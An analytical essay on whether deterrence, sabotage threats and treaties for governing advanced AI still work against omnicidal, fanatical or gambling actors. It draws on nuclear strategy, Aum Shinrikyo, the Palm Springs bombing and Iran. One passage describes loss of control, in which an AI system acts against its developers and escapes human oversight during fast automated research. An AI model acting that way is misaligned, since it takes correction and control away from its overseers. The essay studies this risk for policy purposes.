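# How actors willing to accept mass death affect deterrence and cooperation in AI governance

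## What deterrence and AI agreements assume about the people they restrain

Deterrence means discouraging an act by making it look like a bad choice to whoever is considering it. It has been central to nuclear strategy since the 1950s, and several proposals for governing advanced AI now borrow from it and from the treaties and inspections that developed alongside it. Most of this thinking assumes that the people on the other side fear catastrophe, and usually they do. But some people want mass death, some accept it for the sake of a cause, and some will run a serious risk of it rather than lose. A threat or treaty that works on a cautious government may have little effect on any of them. The effect varies by method, because some ways of stopping an act depend heavily on the other side's fears and others hardly at all.

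### Punishment, denial and prevention

Deterrence by punishment means discouraging an act by threatening to make the actor suffer for it afterwards. The prospect of prison works this way when it persuades someone not to rob a shop. The nuclear version is a threat to destroy an attacker's cities in return for an attack on one's own. Neither threat would physically stop a robber or a missile. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, a 1966 chapter, that the United States was threatening the Soviet Union with a hundred million deaths that would be useless for stopping a Soviet attack, especially since they would come after it.

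Punishment therefore has to work by influencing what the other side chooses to do, and Schelling set out what this requires. The other side must have "something to lose", and whoever makes the threat must know what the other side treasures. The other side must also understand which behaviour will be punished and believe that holding back will spare it, because people who expect to die whatever they do have no reason to comply.

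Deterrence by denial means discouraging an act by making it unlikely to succeed. Swan, in *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity*, gives the example of a thief who expects to gain less from a parked car with a camera nearby, an anti-theft device and nothing valuable on the seats, and probably moves on to an easier one. Missile defence is the nuclear counterpart. Robert McNamara, in his *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* on the 1968 budget, considered a light defence that would give fairly complete protection against the small attack China might be able to mount in the 1970s. He rejected a shield meant to keep American deaths very low against the heaviest Soviet attack because he thought it would be very expensive and probably infeasible. His stated purpose was to limit damage if deterrence failed, but a government that expects a shield to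 stop its few missiles also has less reason to fire them.

Deterrence by denial requires weaker assumptions about the other side than deterrence by punishment does. A car thief who doesn't fear prison can still be deterred if he wants the car and can see that he probably won't get it. But denial requires someone who cares about the odds, and it is less effective against anyone who can fail many times and still try again.

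Prevention means physically stopping an act, so it does not depend on the actor being afraid to die. Prison can prevent crime as well as deter it, since a burglar in a cell cannot burgle. Schelling observed that authorities would measure success at confinement by how many criminals they hold, but success at deterrence by how few they needed to imprison. Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked centrifuges at Iran's nuclear facilities, is a nuclear example of prevention. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a much-debated plan for managing advanced AI, cites it as a precedent for covert sabotage of AI projects.

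One action can do two of these jobs at once. An air raid that destroys a weapons plant may also frighten the government that owned it out of building another. The distinction still matters because the raid can destroy the plant without frightening the government. Schelling used the example of a road junction, where most drivers get their turn by, in effect, threatening a collision and hoping the other driver values his car or his limbs enough to give way. That threat does nothing to an unmanned vehicle, although a bulldozer could still push it aside. Much the same is true of a driver who does not mind crashing.

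### Mutual assured destruction

Mutual assured destruction (MAD) is the condition in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. It is deterrence by punishment with the largest punishment available. In his speech *Mutual Deterrence*, McNamara (1967) described the American half as the ability to inflict "unacceptable damage" on any attacker after absorbing a surprise attack. He said that American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons and that 400 would be enough to destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry.

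However many weapons a country has, they produce this condition only if they can survive a surprise attack. Weapons that can be destroyed on the ground threaten nobody and may even invite the attack. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1958) disputed the common belief that peace followed automatically once both sides had the bomb. A journalist had claimed that ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers could hold off an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that even if the bombers stood at ten separate places, in shelters that could withstand anything except being inside the bomb crater, each would have roughly a one in a million chance of surviving.

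Survival was only one of six hurdles on his list. A retaliating force has to operate for years in peacetime at a bearable cost and without disastrous accidents. It has to survive the attack, and someone has to decide to retaliate and get the order through. The bombers or missiles must then reach enemy territory, get past the defences, and destroy targets that the enemy may have sheltered or evacuated. An enemy can plan its attack around the weakest of the six. Submarines solved much of the survival problem. By 1967, according to McNamara's figures, the United States had 656 missile launchers on 41 submarines, with most of the launchers under the sea at any given time.

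Defence can therefore be destabilising. A defence good enough to stop retaliation takes away the other side's deterrent, and a government that sees its rival building one may feel pressed to strike before it is finished. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted this logic in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which restricted their missile defences and so kept each vulnerable to the other.

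The threat also has to be credible. In McNamara's account, a potential attacker must believe both that the retaliatory force is real and that the will to use it is "unwavering". An enemy might reasonably wonder whether a president would retaliate, since destroying the attacker's cities after an attack has happened saves nobody.

Lastly, the opponent has to mind being destroyed. McNamara described assured destruction as "the certainty of suicide to the aggressor", which restrains only those who want to live. He dealt with that condition in one sentence near the start of the speech, saying that no sane citizen, leader or nation wants thermonuclear war. The journalist whom Wohlstetter criticised had made a similar exception, writing that aggression would appeal only to "an insane adventurer", and Wohlstetter's reply concerned the arithmetic. Planners understandably put their effort elsewhere,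 since they could buy submarines and hardened silos and work at making threats believable, but had to take the enemy's wish to live as given.

"Minding" is also a matter of degree. McNamara's budget memorandum required a force that would deter even in a crisis, when the alternatives might look bad enough to push a leader into starting a nuclear war. So a leader has to dislike destruction more than whatever he expects to happen if he holds back. And the person who decides isn't always the person who suffers. Schelling recalled the bombing of London in 1940, which terrified Londoners but which Churchill's government experienced largely as a problem of disrupted transport and lost work. Fear of a few casualties was not going to change Churchill's decisions. McNamara's answer was to threaten the whole society with losses too great for any government to absorb and carry on. That works on a leader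 who needs, or at least wants, the society to survive.

The United States and the Soviet Union never fought a nuclear war, which gives deterrence theory only limited support, because there would also have been no such war if neither government had ever wanted to attack. Both governments wanted to survive, so their long standoff offers little guidance about an opponent that does not.

### What states fear from advanced AI

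The AI proposals are mostly about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A paper by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the training-data company Scale AI, explains why governments might treat such a system as a matter of survival.

A government may fear that a rival will develop superintelligence first and gain an irreversible lead. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine AI that could find hidden submarines, locate mobile missile launchers, or design an effective missile defence. Any of these would threaten rivals' ability to retaliate after a nuclear strike, on which mutual assured destruction (MAD) depends, and a state with such capabilities might be able to dictate terms to everyone else. These capabilities are conjectural, and some may prove impossible, but a government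 can act on a fear long before anyone has confirmed it. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

Another danger is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they can no longer stop it. This could happen gradually, as companies and armies hand over decisions until they cannot take them back, or suddenly, if one person releases a capable system without safeguards. In the context of a race, Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about automated AI research. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at a hundred times human speed. Even if this made progress only ten times faster overall, a decade of development would fit into a year, and human oversight might not keep up. They judge that losing control would be "highly likely" if people started such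 a process at full speed, but they have not measured that likelihood, and much depends on it.

Loss of control over AI, like nuclear war, could destroy the state responsible along with its rivals. But this risk may deter leaders less, because a leader who launches missiles at a nuclear power can expect retaliation, while one who rushes an AI project faces only a probability of disaster and may persuade himself that it is small.

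Governments also fear what small groups could do with AI's help. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI could give a similar group the expertise Aum lacked, especially in biology, where a small release of a self-replicating pathogen can spread around the world. The worry about motive is greatest with such groups, because one can't assume that a cult wants to survive, as a government seeking dominance presumably does.

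### How states might hold AI development back

Under one proposal, which Hendrycks and colleagues call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would threaten to sabotage any rival project that looks like a bid for dominance. Under another, states would negotiate limits on AI development and verify compliance by inspection, monitoring or technical means. Governments and companies can also try to keep dangerous capabilities from people who would misuse them, by tracking advanced chips, guarding trained models against theft and building safeguards into the systems they offer to customers.

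The threat of sabotage deters a government only if that government would rather hold back than see its project wrecked. The threat can escalate from hacking to missile strikes on data centres and then to wider war, where it relies on the same fear of mass death as MAD. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this, and write that the arrangement requires dangerous AI capabilities to stay with "rational actors". Sabotage has one advantage over nuclear retaliation, which is that carrying it out can still stop the project after the threat fails, even if the target is unafraid. But the saboteur must still hope that the target fears war too much to respond with one.

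Negotiated limits assume that each party cares more about avoiding a catastrophe than about gaining an advantage, at least while its rivals also hold back. Schelling thought that all diplomacy needs some common interest, "if only in the avoidance of mutual damage". Verification can stand in for trust between parties that share such an interest, but it cannot create the interest. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that the interest is strong enough. They argue that armed forces want the capabilities a pause would forbid, such as hacking; that without a way to check, each side would suspect the other of secret work; and that without a threat of force, states would break their promises. They are advocating a rival scheme, and they argue from incentives because there is no record of AI treaties. Their objection also applies mainly to voluntary pauses. In the same paper they favour inspections, on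 the grounds that a state facing sabotage has good reason to let inspectors in. The disagreement is therefore about whether fear of a shared catastrophe can hold an agreement together, or whether the agreement also needs a more immediate and certain penalty.

The main attraction of keeping AI capabilities out of dangerous hands is that it doesn't depend on how the restrained party feels about mass death. Hendrycks and colleagues reason that mutual threats can constrain what rival powers intend, but that terrorists and other rogue actors are less predictable, so governments should limit what such actors are able to do. Their model is the control of fissile material, the uranium and plutonium needed to build a nuclear weapon. This approach still depends on suppliers, including states, chip makers and AI companies, caring enough about mass death to turn customers away and catch smugglers. A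 single indifferent supplier could undo much of the careful ones' work. These controls also come too late for a government that already has its own chips and laboratories, which leaves its rivals with threats, agreements and sabotage.

Which of these assumptions about the fear of mass death does restraint actually need, and what can take their place when they fail?

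## Who accepts mass death, and in what sense

Three kinds of actors might go ahead with a plan that could kill millions. An omnicidal actor is a person or group whose goal is the death of all or nearly all people. A fanatical actor is a leader or group that accepts mass death for the sake of a cause they regard as beyond question. A gambling actor does not want mass death but accepts a substantial risk of it to avoid defeat or gain something valuable.

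The gambler, the fanatic and the omnicidal actor would respond differently if offered what they are after with nobody killed. The gambler would accept at once. So, in principle, would the fanatic, since a revolutionary wants the war only as a means to world revolution. The omnicidal actor would refuse, because he wants the deaths themselves. If the deaths were certain, the gambler would drop the plan but the fanatic would carry on. Real people are harder to classify, because fanatics often hate their enemies enough to count the killing as part of the victory, and a gambler can usually persuade himself that the odds are good.

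Someone with a monstrous aim can still be patient and well organised. Calling all of these actors irrational, much as McNamara set aside anyone who might want a nuclear war as not sane, confuses strange aims with bad reasoning. Althaus and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, point out that Hitler, Stalin and Mao were remarkably good at gaining power. They say fanatical regimes can keep up with more open societies by allowing ordinary practical thinking in some fields, such as weapons research, and by stealing technology. Nazi Germany built the V-2 rocket, and Stalin's Soviet Union built nuclear weapons.

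Dogma can lead such actors to make mistakes. ISIS wasted resources trying to hold Dabiq, a Syrian town of little military value, because a prophecy named it as the site of a final battle. But a rival can't count on such mistakes. Knowing what such an actor wants, and what he would hate to lose, is more useful than knowing whether he is sane.

It also matters whose deaths an actor is prepared to accept. Indifference to one's own death is probably the most common kind, and it is little evidence of indifference to other people's deaths. Japan's kamikaze pilots, for example, died for a country they wanted to survive. A ruler who is indifferent to the deaths of his own people often has a strong wish to stay alive, and he can survive a famine that kills millions of them. Althaus and colleagues observe that many fanatics will die for their cause, whereas people with psychopathic or narcissistic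 traits tend to protect themselves.

Indifference to everyone's death is much rarer, and even people who profess it may exempt themselves and their friends. RISE, a small Chicago group of the 1970s, wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a few enlightened revolutionaries, and its members presumably wanted to survive.

### Why anyone would want everyone dead

In *Existential Terrorism*, the terrorism researchers Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) identified three families of belief that a group might plausibly share and that could lead it to try to destroy humanity or civilisation.

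One of them is called cathartic utopianism. Its followers think the present world is so corrupt that someone or something must destroy it before a better one can begin. Versions of this belief turn up in extreme readings of most major religions, in new religious movements and among some groups that expect rescue by extraterrestrials. Many of these believers expect a chosen few to survive and rebuild, while others expect to lose their bodies and continue in some higher form. Most are content to prepare and wait, but the dangerous ones think they have to start the destruction themselves. They fall somewhere between the fanatical and the omnicidal, because they want nearly everybody dead but only as a step towards something else. Their plans could therefore change if a prophet reinterpreted the prophecy.

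Another family is extreme environmentalism, which holds that humanity, or at least its civilisation, must end so that other species can flourish. The Finnish activist Pentti Linkola said he would press a button and sacrifice himself without hesitation if it meant millions of people would die. Ted Kaczynski, the American known as the Unabomber, would have been satisfied with destroying civilisation and returning people to the Stone Age.

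American officials recently named this outlook "Eco-Nihilist/Anti-Human Extremism". Boguslaw and Klippenstein (2026) reported the label in *New "Terrorist" Threat* and attacked it as a way of treating pessimists as terrorists. Their criticism has some merit, because pessimism about humanity's effect on the planet is common and rarely leads to violence.

The remaining family of views is motivated by compassion. Strong negative utilitarianism is the view that morality is about minimising suffering and that increasing happiness has no moral weight. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out that this view seems to justify a "benevolent world-exploder", who would end all suffering by ending all life. Smart meant this as an objection to the theory, but someone could also act on it. As of 2023, Kallenborn and Ackerman knew of no violent group or individual that had explicitly adopted the idea.

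Creeds that recommend killing everyone matter much more for groups than for individuals. Among eight billion people, a few will almost certainly want to end the world out of despair, delusion or a personal philosophy, and they don't have to persuade anyone else. But doing damage on that scale is far harder for one person than for a group, and a group needs members who share the aim. People join ordinary violent movements because of a relative, a romance or a taste for excitement. Kallenborn and Ackerman doubt that such motives would bring many people to accept worldwide destruction. A group with that aim therefore needs a creed that members can teach each other, and few creeds of this kind attract a following.

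This has probably given the world some protection, but that protection depends on mass killing requiring a group. If technology lets one person do the work of a team, isolated individuals, who are more numerous and harder to spot, become a more serious concern.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the Tokyo subway attack, came closer than any other known group to combining an apocalyptic aim with the money and skills to pursue it. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, immersed himself in apocalyptic literature and came to believe that Aum had to bring on the coming catastrophe, from which he would emerge as a new Christ. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism's Existential Threat*, an article by Kallenborn and Ackerman, adds that Aum hoped to start a war between the United States and the Soviet Union, but the Soviet Union had dissolved more than three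 years before the subway attack.

Aum first tried politics, but Asahara and the two dozen followers who ran with him for the Japanese parliament in 1990 all lost. The cult then turned to violence and sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, as well as a machine for causing earthquakes. By the mid-1990s it had unusual resources for such a project. It claimed about 10,000 members in Japan and more in Russia, and it had recruited trained scientists. Estimates of its wealth range from hundreds of millions of dollars to over a billion.

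Aum's attacks fell far short of its plan. Its attempts to spread disease in the early 1990s harmed nobody, as far as anyone knows. Its chemists had more success with sarin, which the cult released in Matsumoto in 1994, killing eight people, and then on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995. The Tokyo attack killed 13 people, far fewer than it could have, because the cult had made the sarin in a hurry and released it crudely.

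Although Aum wanted the end of the world, Asahara also seems to have timed the attack to protect the group. The police were about to raid Aum's buildings, and the attack was apparently meant to throw them into confusion. The police raided the buildings anyway, two days after the attack.

Aum's example supports the idea that a group needs a shared creed, but most of Aum's members knew nothing about the weapons. An inner circle made and used them, while thousands of followers supplied money and labour for what they took to be a religious community. A plan for mass killing may therefore need only a few people who accept it, provided they can draw on the loyalty of many who do not know about it.

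The cult also shows that the label "irrational" is a poor guide to how dangerous a group is. The same organisation looked for an earthquake machine and built a chemical weapons plant. A police officer who dismissed its leaders because they held crank beliefs, as they did, would have badly underestimated the danger.

### The Palm Springs bombing

On 17 May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus, aged 25, set off a car bomb at a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The explosion killed him, injured several other people and gutted the clinic, but the embryos stored there survived. The Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* attributes the attack to pro-mortalism and anti-natalism, and summarizes his belief that nobody should be born without consenting and that non-existence is best. *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive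 chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* (Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz, 2025) quotes a recording in which Bartkus apparently called himself "anti-life".

This looks very much like the compassionate route to omnicide for which Kallenborn and Ackerman had found no example two years earlier. But Bartkus attacked a fertility clinic, and he is not known to have had any plan to kill humanity at large. It is also unclear whether he meant to die. The Justice Department called the attack a suicide bombing, while Ding and colleagues reported that investigators had not said whether he intended to kill himself.

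The case has drawn attention partly because Bartkus used AI. According to the Justice Department, records from an AI chat application show that he researched explosives there in January, about four months before the attack. Prosecutors did not say how much he learned from it. They also accused Daniel Park, 32, of sending him large quantities of chemicals and staying with him for two weeks while the two men ran experiments in a garage. No court tested the accusations against Park, who died in custody on 24 June 2025, according to Cliffipedia's *2025 Palm Springs fertility clinic bombing*. The episode is good evidence that a person with such beliefs will turn to a chatbot for help, but not that the chatbot made the attack possible.

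The two men had met in online forums about anti-natalism, the view that people should stop having children. They found a shared ideology there without a leader or a commune. Finding more recruits was evidently harder. In March 2025 Park posted in one of the forums looking for anti-natalists around Washington state to join a protest or just meet in person, but Ding and colleagues note that nobody replied publicly.

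### What the FBI means by nihilistic violent extremism

The FBI now has a category for the people behind some of this violence, "nihilistic violent extremists". Its definition, quoted by Just Security, covers people who commit crimes for political, social or religious goals that come mainly from "a hatred of society at large", and who want to make society collapse by spreading indiscriminate chaos. A further sentence of the definition, which KEYT also quotes, adds that they pursue this by corrupting and exploiting vulnerable people, often children. The extremism researcher Jacob Ware said on a Lawfare podcast that the term first appeared in court documents in March 2025, in the case of Nikita Casap, who murdered his parents and intended to kill President Trump.

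Researchers disagree about whether nihilistic extremism is a distinct category. PERIL, a research lab that tracks extremist violence, sorts the competing definitions by how much room they leave for ideology. At one end, a 2026 Lawfare piece argues that the term contradicts itself, because a nihilist believes in no purpose and an extremist must have one. A British parliamentary committee uses the term only where there is no ideological motive. Europol, the EU's police agency, allows for some ideology as long as it is incoherent, and the FBI includes people with political or religious aims if they want society to collapse. Critics writing for Just Security think the official American definition is too broad and still misses much of the violence.

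PERIL's definition includes people who carry out attacks whether or not they expect them to advance any movement. According to PERIL, these people act mainly for personal meaning, gratification and notoriety. They don't fit neatly into any of the three types. Someone who kills for fame may have no opinion on whether humanity should exist, and may want an audience to survive.

FBI Deputy Director Christopher Raia told a congressional committee in November 2026 that the bureau had more than 1,474 pending cases of nihilistic extremism, about 85 per cent more than earlier in the year (IANS, *US: FBI reports 85 pc rise in 'nihilistic' extremism cases*, 2026). The figure counts investigations, not attacks or convictions. Many of the FBI's warnings concern online networks, such as one called 764, that blackmail children into increasingly harmful acts. The FBI cautions that some participants want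 sexual gratification or status.

The trend is also hard to interpret. In December 2025 the FBI reported more than 350 investigations connected to 764 and similar groups, according to NCITE's *Prosecuting Nihilistic Violent Extremism* (2025). An 85 per cent rise from 350 would give about 650 cases, less than half of Raia's figure, so the two counts probably cover different things. Neither measures how many people want humanity dead, because someone can want society to collapse and still expect to enjoy life afterwards.

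### What leaders have said and done

Leaders matter more than cults because they may already have weapons that could cause mass death. But they also have reasons to sound more reckless than they are.

In Moscow in November 1957, Mao Zedong told a meeting of communist leaders that a nuclear war might kill a third or even half of the world's 2.7 billion people. He said the survivors would live in a socialist world and the population would eventually recover. Taken literally, his remarks are those of a fanatical actor willing to accept that many deaths for a socialist world.

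Mao was more careful in practice, at least with countries that could destroy China. When his forces shelled the Nationalist-held island of Quemoy in 1958, he told them not to fire on American ships. On the day of its first nuclear test in 1964, China promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and for decades it kept a small arsenal. In 1969, when border fighting raised fears of a Soviet nuclear strike, China's leaders dispersed from Beijing and the government entered talks with the Soviet Union. Mao's speech may well have been a bluff, since China had no bomb in 1957 and could only gain from seeming unafraid of other countries' bombs.

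Mao's record suggests that he could tolerate enormous losses among his own people but was wary of a war that might end his rule. His Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, led to a famine that killed tens of millions of people, and he pressed on with it after learning that people were starving.

Fidel Castro is harder to judge because he never controlled the missiles. On 26 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, he expected an American attack within days. He wrote to Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev that if the Americans invaded to occupy Cuba, the Soviet Union should never let them strike first with nuclear weapons and should remove the danger for good. Khrushchev took this as a proposal for a nuclear first strike and answered that it would have started a world war. Castro replied that he had meant a response to an invasion already under way.

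At a conference in Havana in 1992, Castro told McNamara that he had recommended using nuclear weapons during the 1962 missile crisis and had known that Cuba would be destroyed. This was less fanatical than it sounds, because Castro also believed that he and his revolution might be about to perish anyway, so he had less to lose. In 2010 he told the journalist Jeffrey Goldberg that his advice had not been worth it. A leader's willingness to see his country destroyed can evidently depend a good deal on his immediate circumstances.

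On 19 March 1945, with the war lost, Adolf Hitler ordered the destruction of transport, communications, industry and supplies inside Germany that the enemy might use. Albert Speer, his armaments minister, later recalled Hitler saying that there was no need to consider what Germans would need to survive, because they had proved the weaker people and the best of them were already dead. Speer had a motive to embellish, since he presented himself as the man who resisted, but the order itself is on record. Hitler had gambled repeatedly before this, but by the end he no longer seems to have cared whether his own nation outlived him.

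The demolition order mostly failed. Speer, army officers, local officials and factory managers ignored or softened it because they expected to go on living in Germany. A leader who accepts mass death usually needs help from people who don't, and they may refuse. But Hitler found plenty of help for the Holocaust, which he had threatened in public in January 1939. Threats of mass death can be bluffs, but dismissing them all will sometimes be a disastrous mistake.

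### How much mass killing comes from fanaticism

Althaus and colleagues tried to measure what share of the killing in history ideological fanatics were responsible for. They define ideological fanaticism by three traits, which they call the fanatical triad: absolute factual and moral certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an irredeemably evil "them", and a willingness to use any means, including extreme violence. They treat each trait as a matter of degree and think the most dangerous cases require high levels of all three.

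They then looked at mass violence since 1800 and judged that fanaticism was a major driver of eight of the ten deadliest episodes. These include the Taiping Rebellion, in which the followers of a self-proclaimed messiah fought a holy war in nineteenth-century China, and the killings under Stalin, Mao and Hitler. The exceptions are King Leopold's Congo, which they attributed mainly to greed, and the First World War, which they attributed mainly to competition between powers.

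Althaus and colleagues counted 116 events that each killed more than 100,000 people, for a total of 266 million deaths. The worst ten account for 68 per cent of that total, which supports focusing on those ten episodes. In a wider tally, the same researchers attribute 69 per cent of deaths from mass violence since 1800 to fanatical actors and 16 per cent to actors who were clearly not fanatical.

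These figures depend heavily on judgement. Calling fanaticism a "major driver" means it was among the handful of most important causes, alongside things like economic collapse and personal ambition. The figures include only intentional killing, which leaves out accidental famines and epidemics. They also depend on where one episode ends and another begins, and the Second World War is split into three entries. The people who compiled them say that they are not historians and that some death tolls are very uncertain. A sceptic might add that these people set out to study fanaticism and also decided which killers were fanatics.

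The sharpest objections came from a reader commenting on the essay, who argued that the Mongols killed on a vast scale simply to build an empire and were religiously tolerant. In this reader's view, ideology often has little control over the forces behind mass killing, which would kill just as many people without it. Germany's grievances after the First World War, for example, might have led to another war anyway. The reader granted that some atrocities, such as Stalin's Great Purge, really were ideological, but thought mass killing usually results from an imbalance of power, as when European colonisers met peoples who could not match their weapons.

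A co-author replied that the period of American dominance from about 1990 to 2015 was fairly peaceful despite an extreme imbalance of power, so a great deal must depend on the dominant power's values. The reader answered that values can change, which makes the imbalance dangerous in itself. Both may be right, since a fanatic needs power to kill many people, and a dominant state may have no wish to do so. The elephant example does show how hard it is to tell fanatics from gamblers after the fact. Hitler's invasion of the Soviet Union was both a racial crusade and a reckless bet on a quick victory.

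The tally is also a limited guide to deterrence, because most of the dead belonged to groups the killers hated or wanted to rule. A regime that will murder millions of its enemies may still be anxious to preserve itself, as Stalin's was, so the killings don't show whether threats can restrain it. Imperial Japan is a better example of a government that accepted enormous losses on its own side. Althaus and colleagues note that it fought on after its fleet was lost and its cities burned, but did eventually surrender, after the second atomic bomb.

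### When large numbers stop registering

People can also accept mass death without hatred or strong beliefs. The psychologist Paul Slovic has studied psychic numbing, in which people become less sensitive to each additional death as the total grows. The term comes from the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who used it for the emotional shutdown he found among survivors of Hiroshima. In Slovic's account, the first death in a disaster affects us strongly, but we feel almost no difference between 87 deaths and 88. People can understand how large a death toll is without feeling much about it, which makes them less likely to act.

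In an experiment that Slovic and colleagues published in 1997, participants said how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when a disease threatened 15,000 people and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000. In effect, participants valued each life much less when more lives were at stake. They seem to have responded more to the proportion of people saved than to the number.

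The political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino found something similar about nuclear war in a study published in 2017. They asked a sample of Americans to imagine a war with Iran in which the United States could either invade and lose about 20,000 soldiers or drop a nuclear weapon on an Iranian city. Close to 60 per cent said they would approve of the nuclear strike if a president ordered it, and the share was about the same whether the bomb was expected to kill 100,000 civilians or two million.

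Survey respondents face no consequences for their answers, and a president with real casualty estimates might well hesitate more. The result also partly reflects loyalty to one's own soldiers, not just numbing. But if numbing has even some effect in a crisis, an ordinary leader may weigh a tenfold increase in deaths as only slightly worse. He may take a gamble he would refuse if he could feel the full scale of the possible deaths, without being a fanatic or wanting to kill anyone. Leaders also have several other reasons to gamble.

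### How many such people there are

Omnicidal actors with any real capability appear to be extremely rare. Kallenborn and Ackerman can name only a small number of groups over half a century, several of which wanted some people to survive. They rate the chance of terrorists causing human extinction or the collapse of civilisation as extremely low, at least in the near to medium term. Individuals who would like everyone to die must be more numerous, but nobody knows how many. Most never do anything that draws attention, and someone arrested early for an ordinary crime may never reveal his wider ambitions.

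Fanatics are much more common, although estimates depend on the definition used. Althaus and colleagues suggest that between 500 million and one billion people might be fanatics, roughly 6 to 12 per cent of the world's population. They base this mainly on surveys asking whether people support ideological or religious violence, and they warn that the result is highly uncertain. It is surely far too high as an estimate of people who would accept mass death, because telling a pollster that violence is sometimes justified commits the respondent to nothing and is very different from agreeing to the loss of a city.

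Their count of governments may be more useful. They regard only three authoritarian states, Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan, as clearly ruled by fanatical ideologies. Together these states have about 2 per cent of the world's people and 0.5 per cent of its economic output. Other observers would list different states. Even with a correct list, we would not know which of these governments would accept their own destruction, and North Korea's has spent decades trying to ensure its survival.

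Gambling actors are probably the most common of the three types among people who control armies, because an ordinary leader can become one when things go badly. They are also the hardest to count, because a successful gamble looks like good judgement afterwards and leaders seldom record what odds of catastrophe they thought they were accepting.

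## The deterrence calculation when deaths do not count as a cost

Retaliation can cost an actor several things, and mass death is only one of them. A simple inequality helps to show how much of a threat remains when he does not mind the deaths. He holds back if

p(λD + R) > πB

The left side is what the actor expects to lose by acting. Here p is the chance of punishment, D is the number of deaths the punishment would bring, λ is the weight he puts on each death, and R is the value to him of everything else he would lose, such as his life, his rule or his cause. The right side is what he expects to gain, where π is the chance that the act succeeds and B is the value of success to him.

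These are all the actor's own estimates, so a retaliatory force he doesn't believe in adds nothing to the left side. The inequality is only an illustration, because nobody can measure λ or put a leader's life and his cause on a common scale.

### Working through the numbers

Suppose success is worth 100 to the actor, he puts the chance of punishment at 0.8, and the punishment would kill 1,000 people. Suppose also that there are no defences, so the act is certain to succeed (π = 1).

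A leader who counts each death as a loss of 1, and who would lose another 200 himself, expects to lose 0.8 × (1,000 + 200) = 960 for a gain of 100. He holds back, and would still do so if he thought the chance of punishment was only one in ten.

If he does not care about the deaths, λ is 0 and the thousand deaths drop out of the sum. He still expects to lose 0.8 × 200 = 160, so the threat still works. He might be a tyrant who does not care whether his people die but wants to stay in power. But the threat has much less room for error, because it now fails if he thinks he has more than a 50% chance of escaping punishment.

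The threat also fails if he has little else to lose. With R at 50, he expects to lose 40, and even certain punishment would only raise that to 50. Threatening to kill more people does not increase his expected loss. Better defences help. If they cut his chance of success to 0.3, his expected gain falls to 30, and an expected loss of 40 is enough to stop him.

An omnicidal actor counts the deaths as a benefit. With λ at −0.1, a thousand deaths are worth 100 to him, more than the 50 he would lose himself. The left side is 0.8 × (−100 + 50) = −40. Defences cannot make this threat deter him, because he would launch even a hopeless attack to provoke the retaliation. A larger retaliation would make the attack more attractive.

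| Actor | λ | R | π | Expected loss | Expected gain | Does he hold back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minds the deaths | 1 | 200 | 1 | 960 | 100 | Yes |
| Indifferent, much to lose | 0 | 200 | 1 | 160 | 100 | Yes |
| Indifferent, little to lose | 0 | 50 | 1 | 40 | 100 | No |
| Indifferent, little to lose, facing good defences | 0 | 50 | 0.3 | 40 | 30 | Yes |
| Omnicidal | −0.1 | 50 | any | −40 | 0 to 100 | No |

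Threatening the omnicidal actor with prison would deter him slightly better than threatening to bomb his country, since it would remove the deaths from the sum and bring the left side back to 40. But prevention is the only practical option, because someone who wants everybody dead would presumably value success at far more than 100, and few people would be left to punish him if his attack came close to succeeding.

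McNamara's calculation that 400 weapons would be enough was mostly about D, which matters only to a leader who gives the deaths some weight. Nuclear retaliation would normally also end a leader's life and rule, so through R it can deter even a leader who is indifferent to the deaths. Oxford University Press (2012) published a similar argument about Iran on its blog. The post distinguished an irrational adversary from a "crazy" one, who is wholly unpredictable. It argued that Iran's leaders might at times prefer a religious apocalypse to avoiding military destruction and still respond to threats against other things they value.

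The inequality leaves out Schelling's condition that the actor must expect to be spared if he holds back. *Deterring Terrorism* (Trager and Zagorcheva, 2006) includes this condition in its definition of deterrence, as an offer that accompanies the threat. Suppose the indifferent leader with 200 to lose thinks there is a 0.5 chance that his enemies will kill or depose him even if he doesn't attack. Attacking raises his risk only from 0.5 to 0.8, so the threat adds an expected loss of 0.3 × 200 = 60, and a gain of 100 outweighs it. A government can therefore weaken its own threat by convincing an enemy leader that holding back won't save him.

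### Would mutual destruction deter Iran?

The longest argument about whether a government could have a λ of zero or less concerns Iran. In August 2006 the historian Bernard Lewis, in *On the chances "MAD" would deter Iran from using nukes*, argued that the country's rulers had an apocalyptic worldview that set them apart from every other government with nuclear weapons. Using a bomb on Israel would probably kill the Palestinians as well, but he thought Iran's leaders did not care about that. He also thought a "suicide or martyrdom complex" had made the threat of Israeli retaliation less of a deterrent. On the view he attributed to them, Muslims who died in the exchange would go straight to heaven. Israel National News quotes him as writing that for people who think this way, MAD "is not a constraint; it is an inducement."

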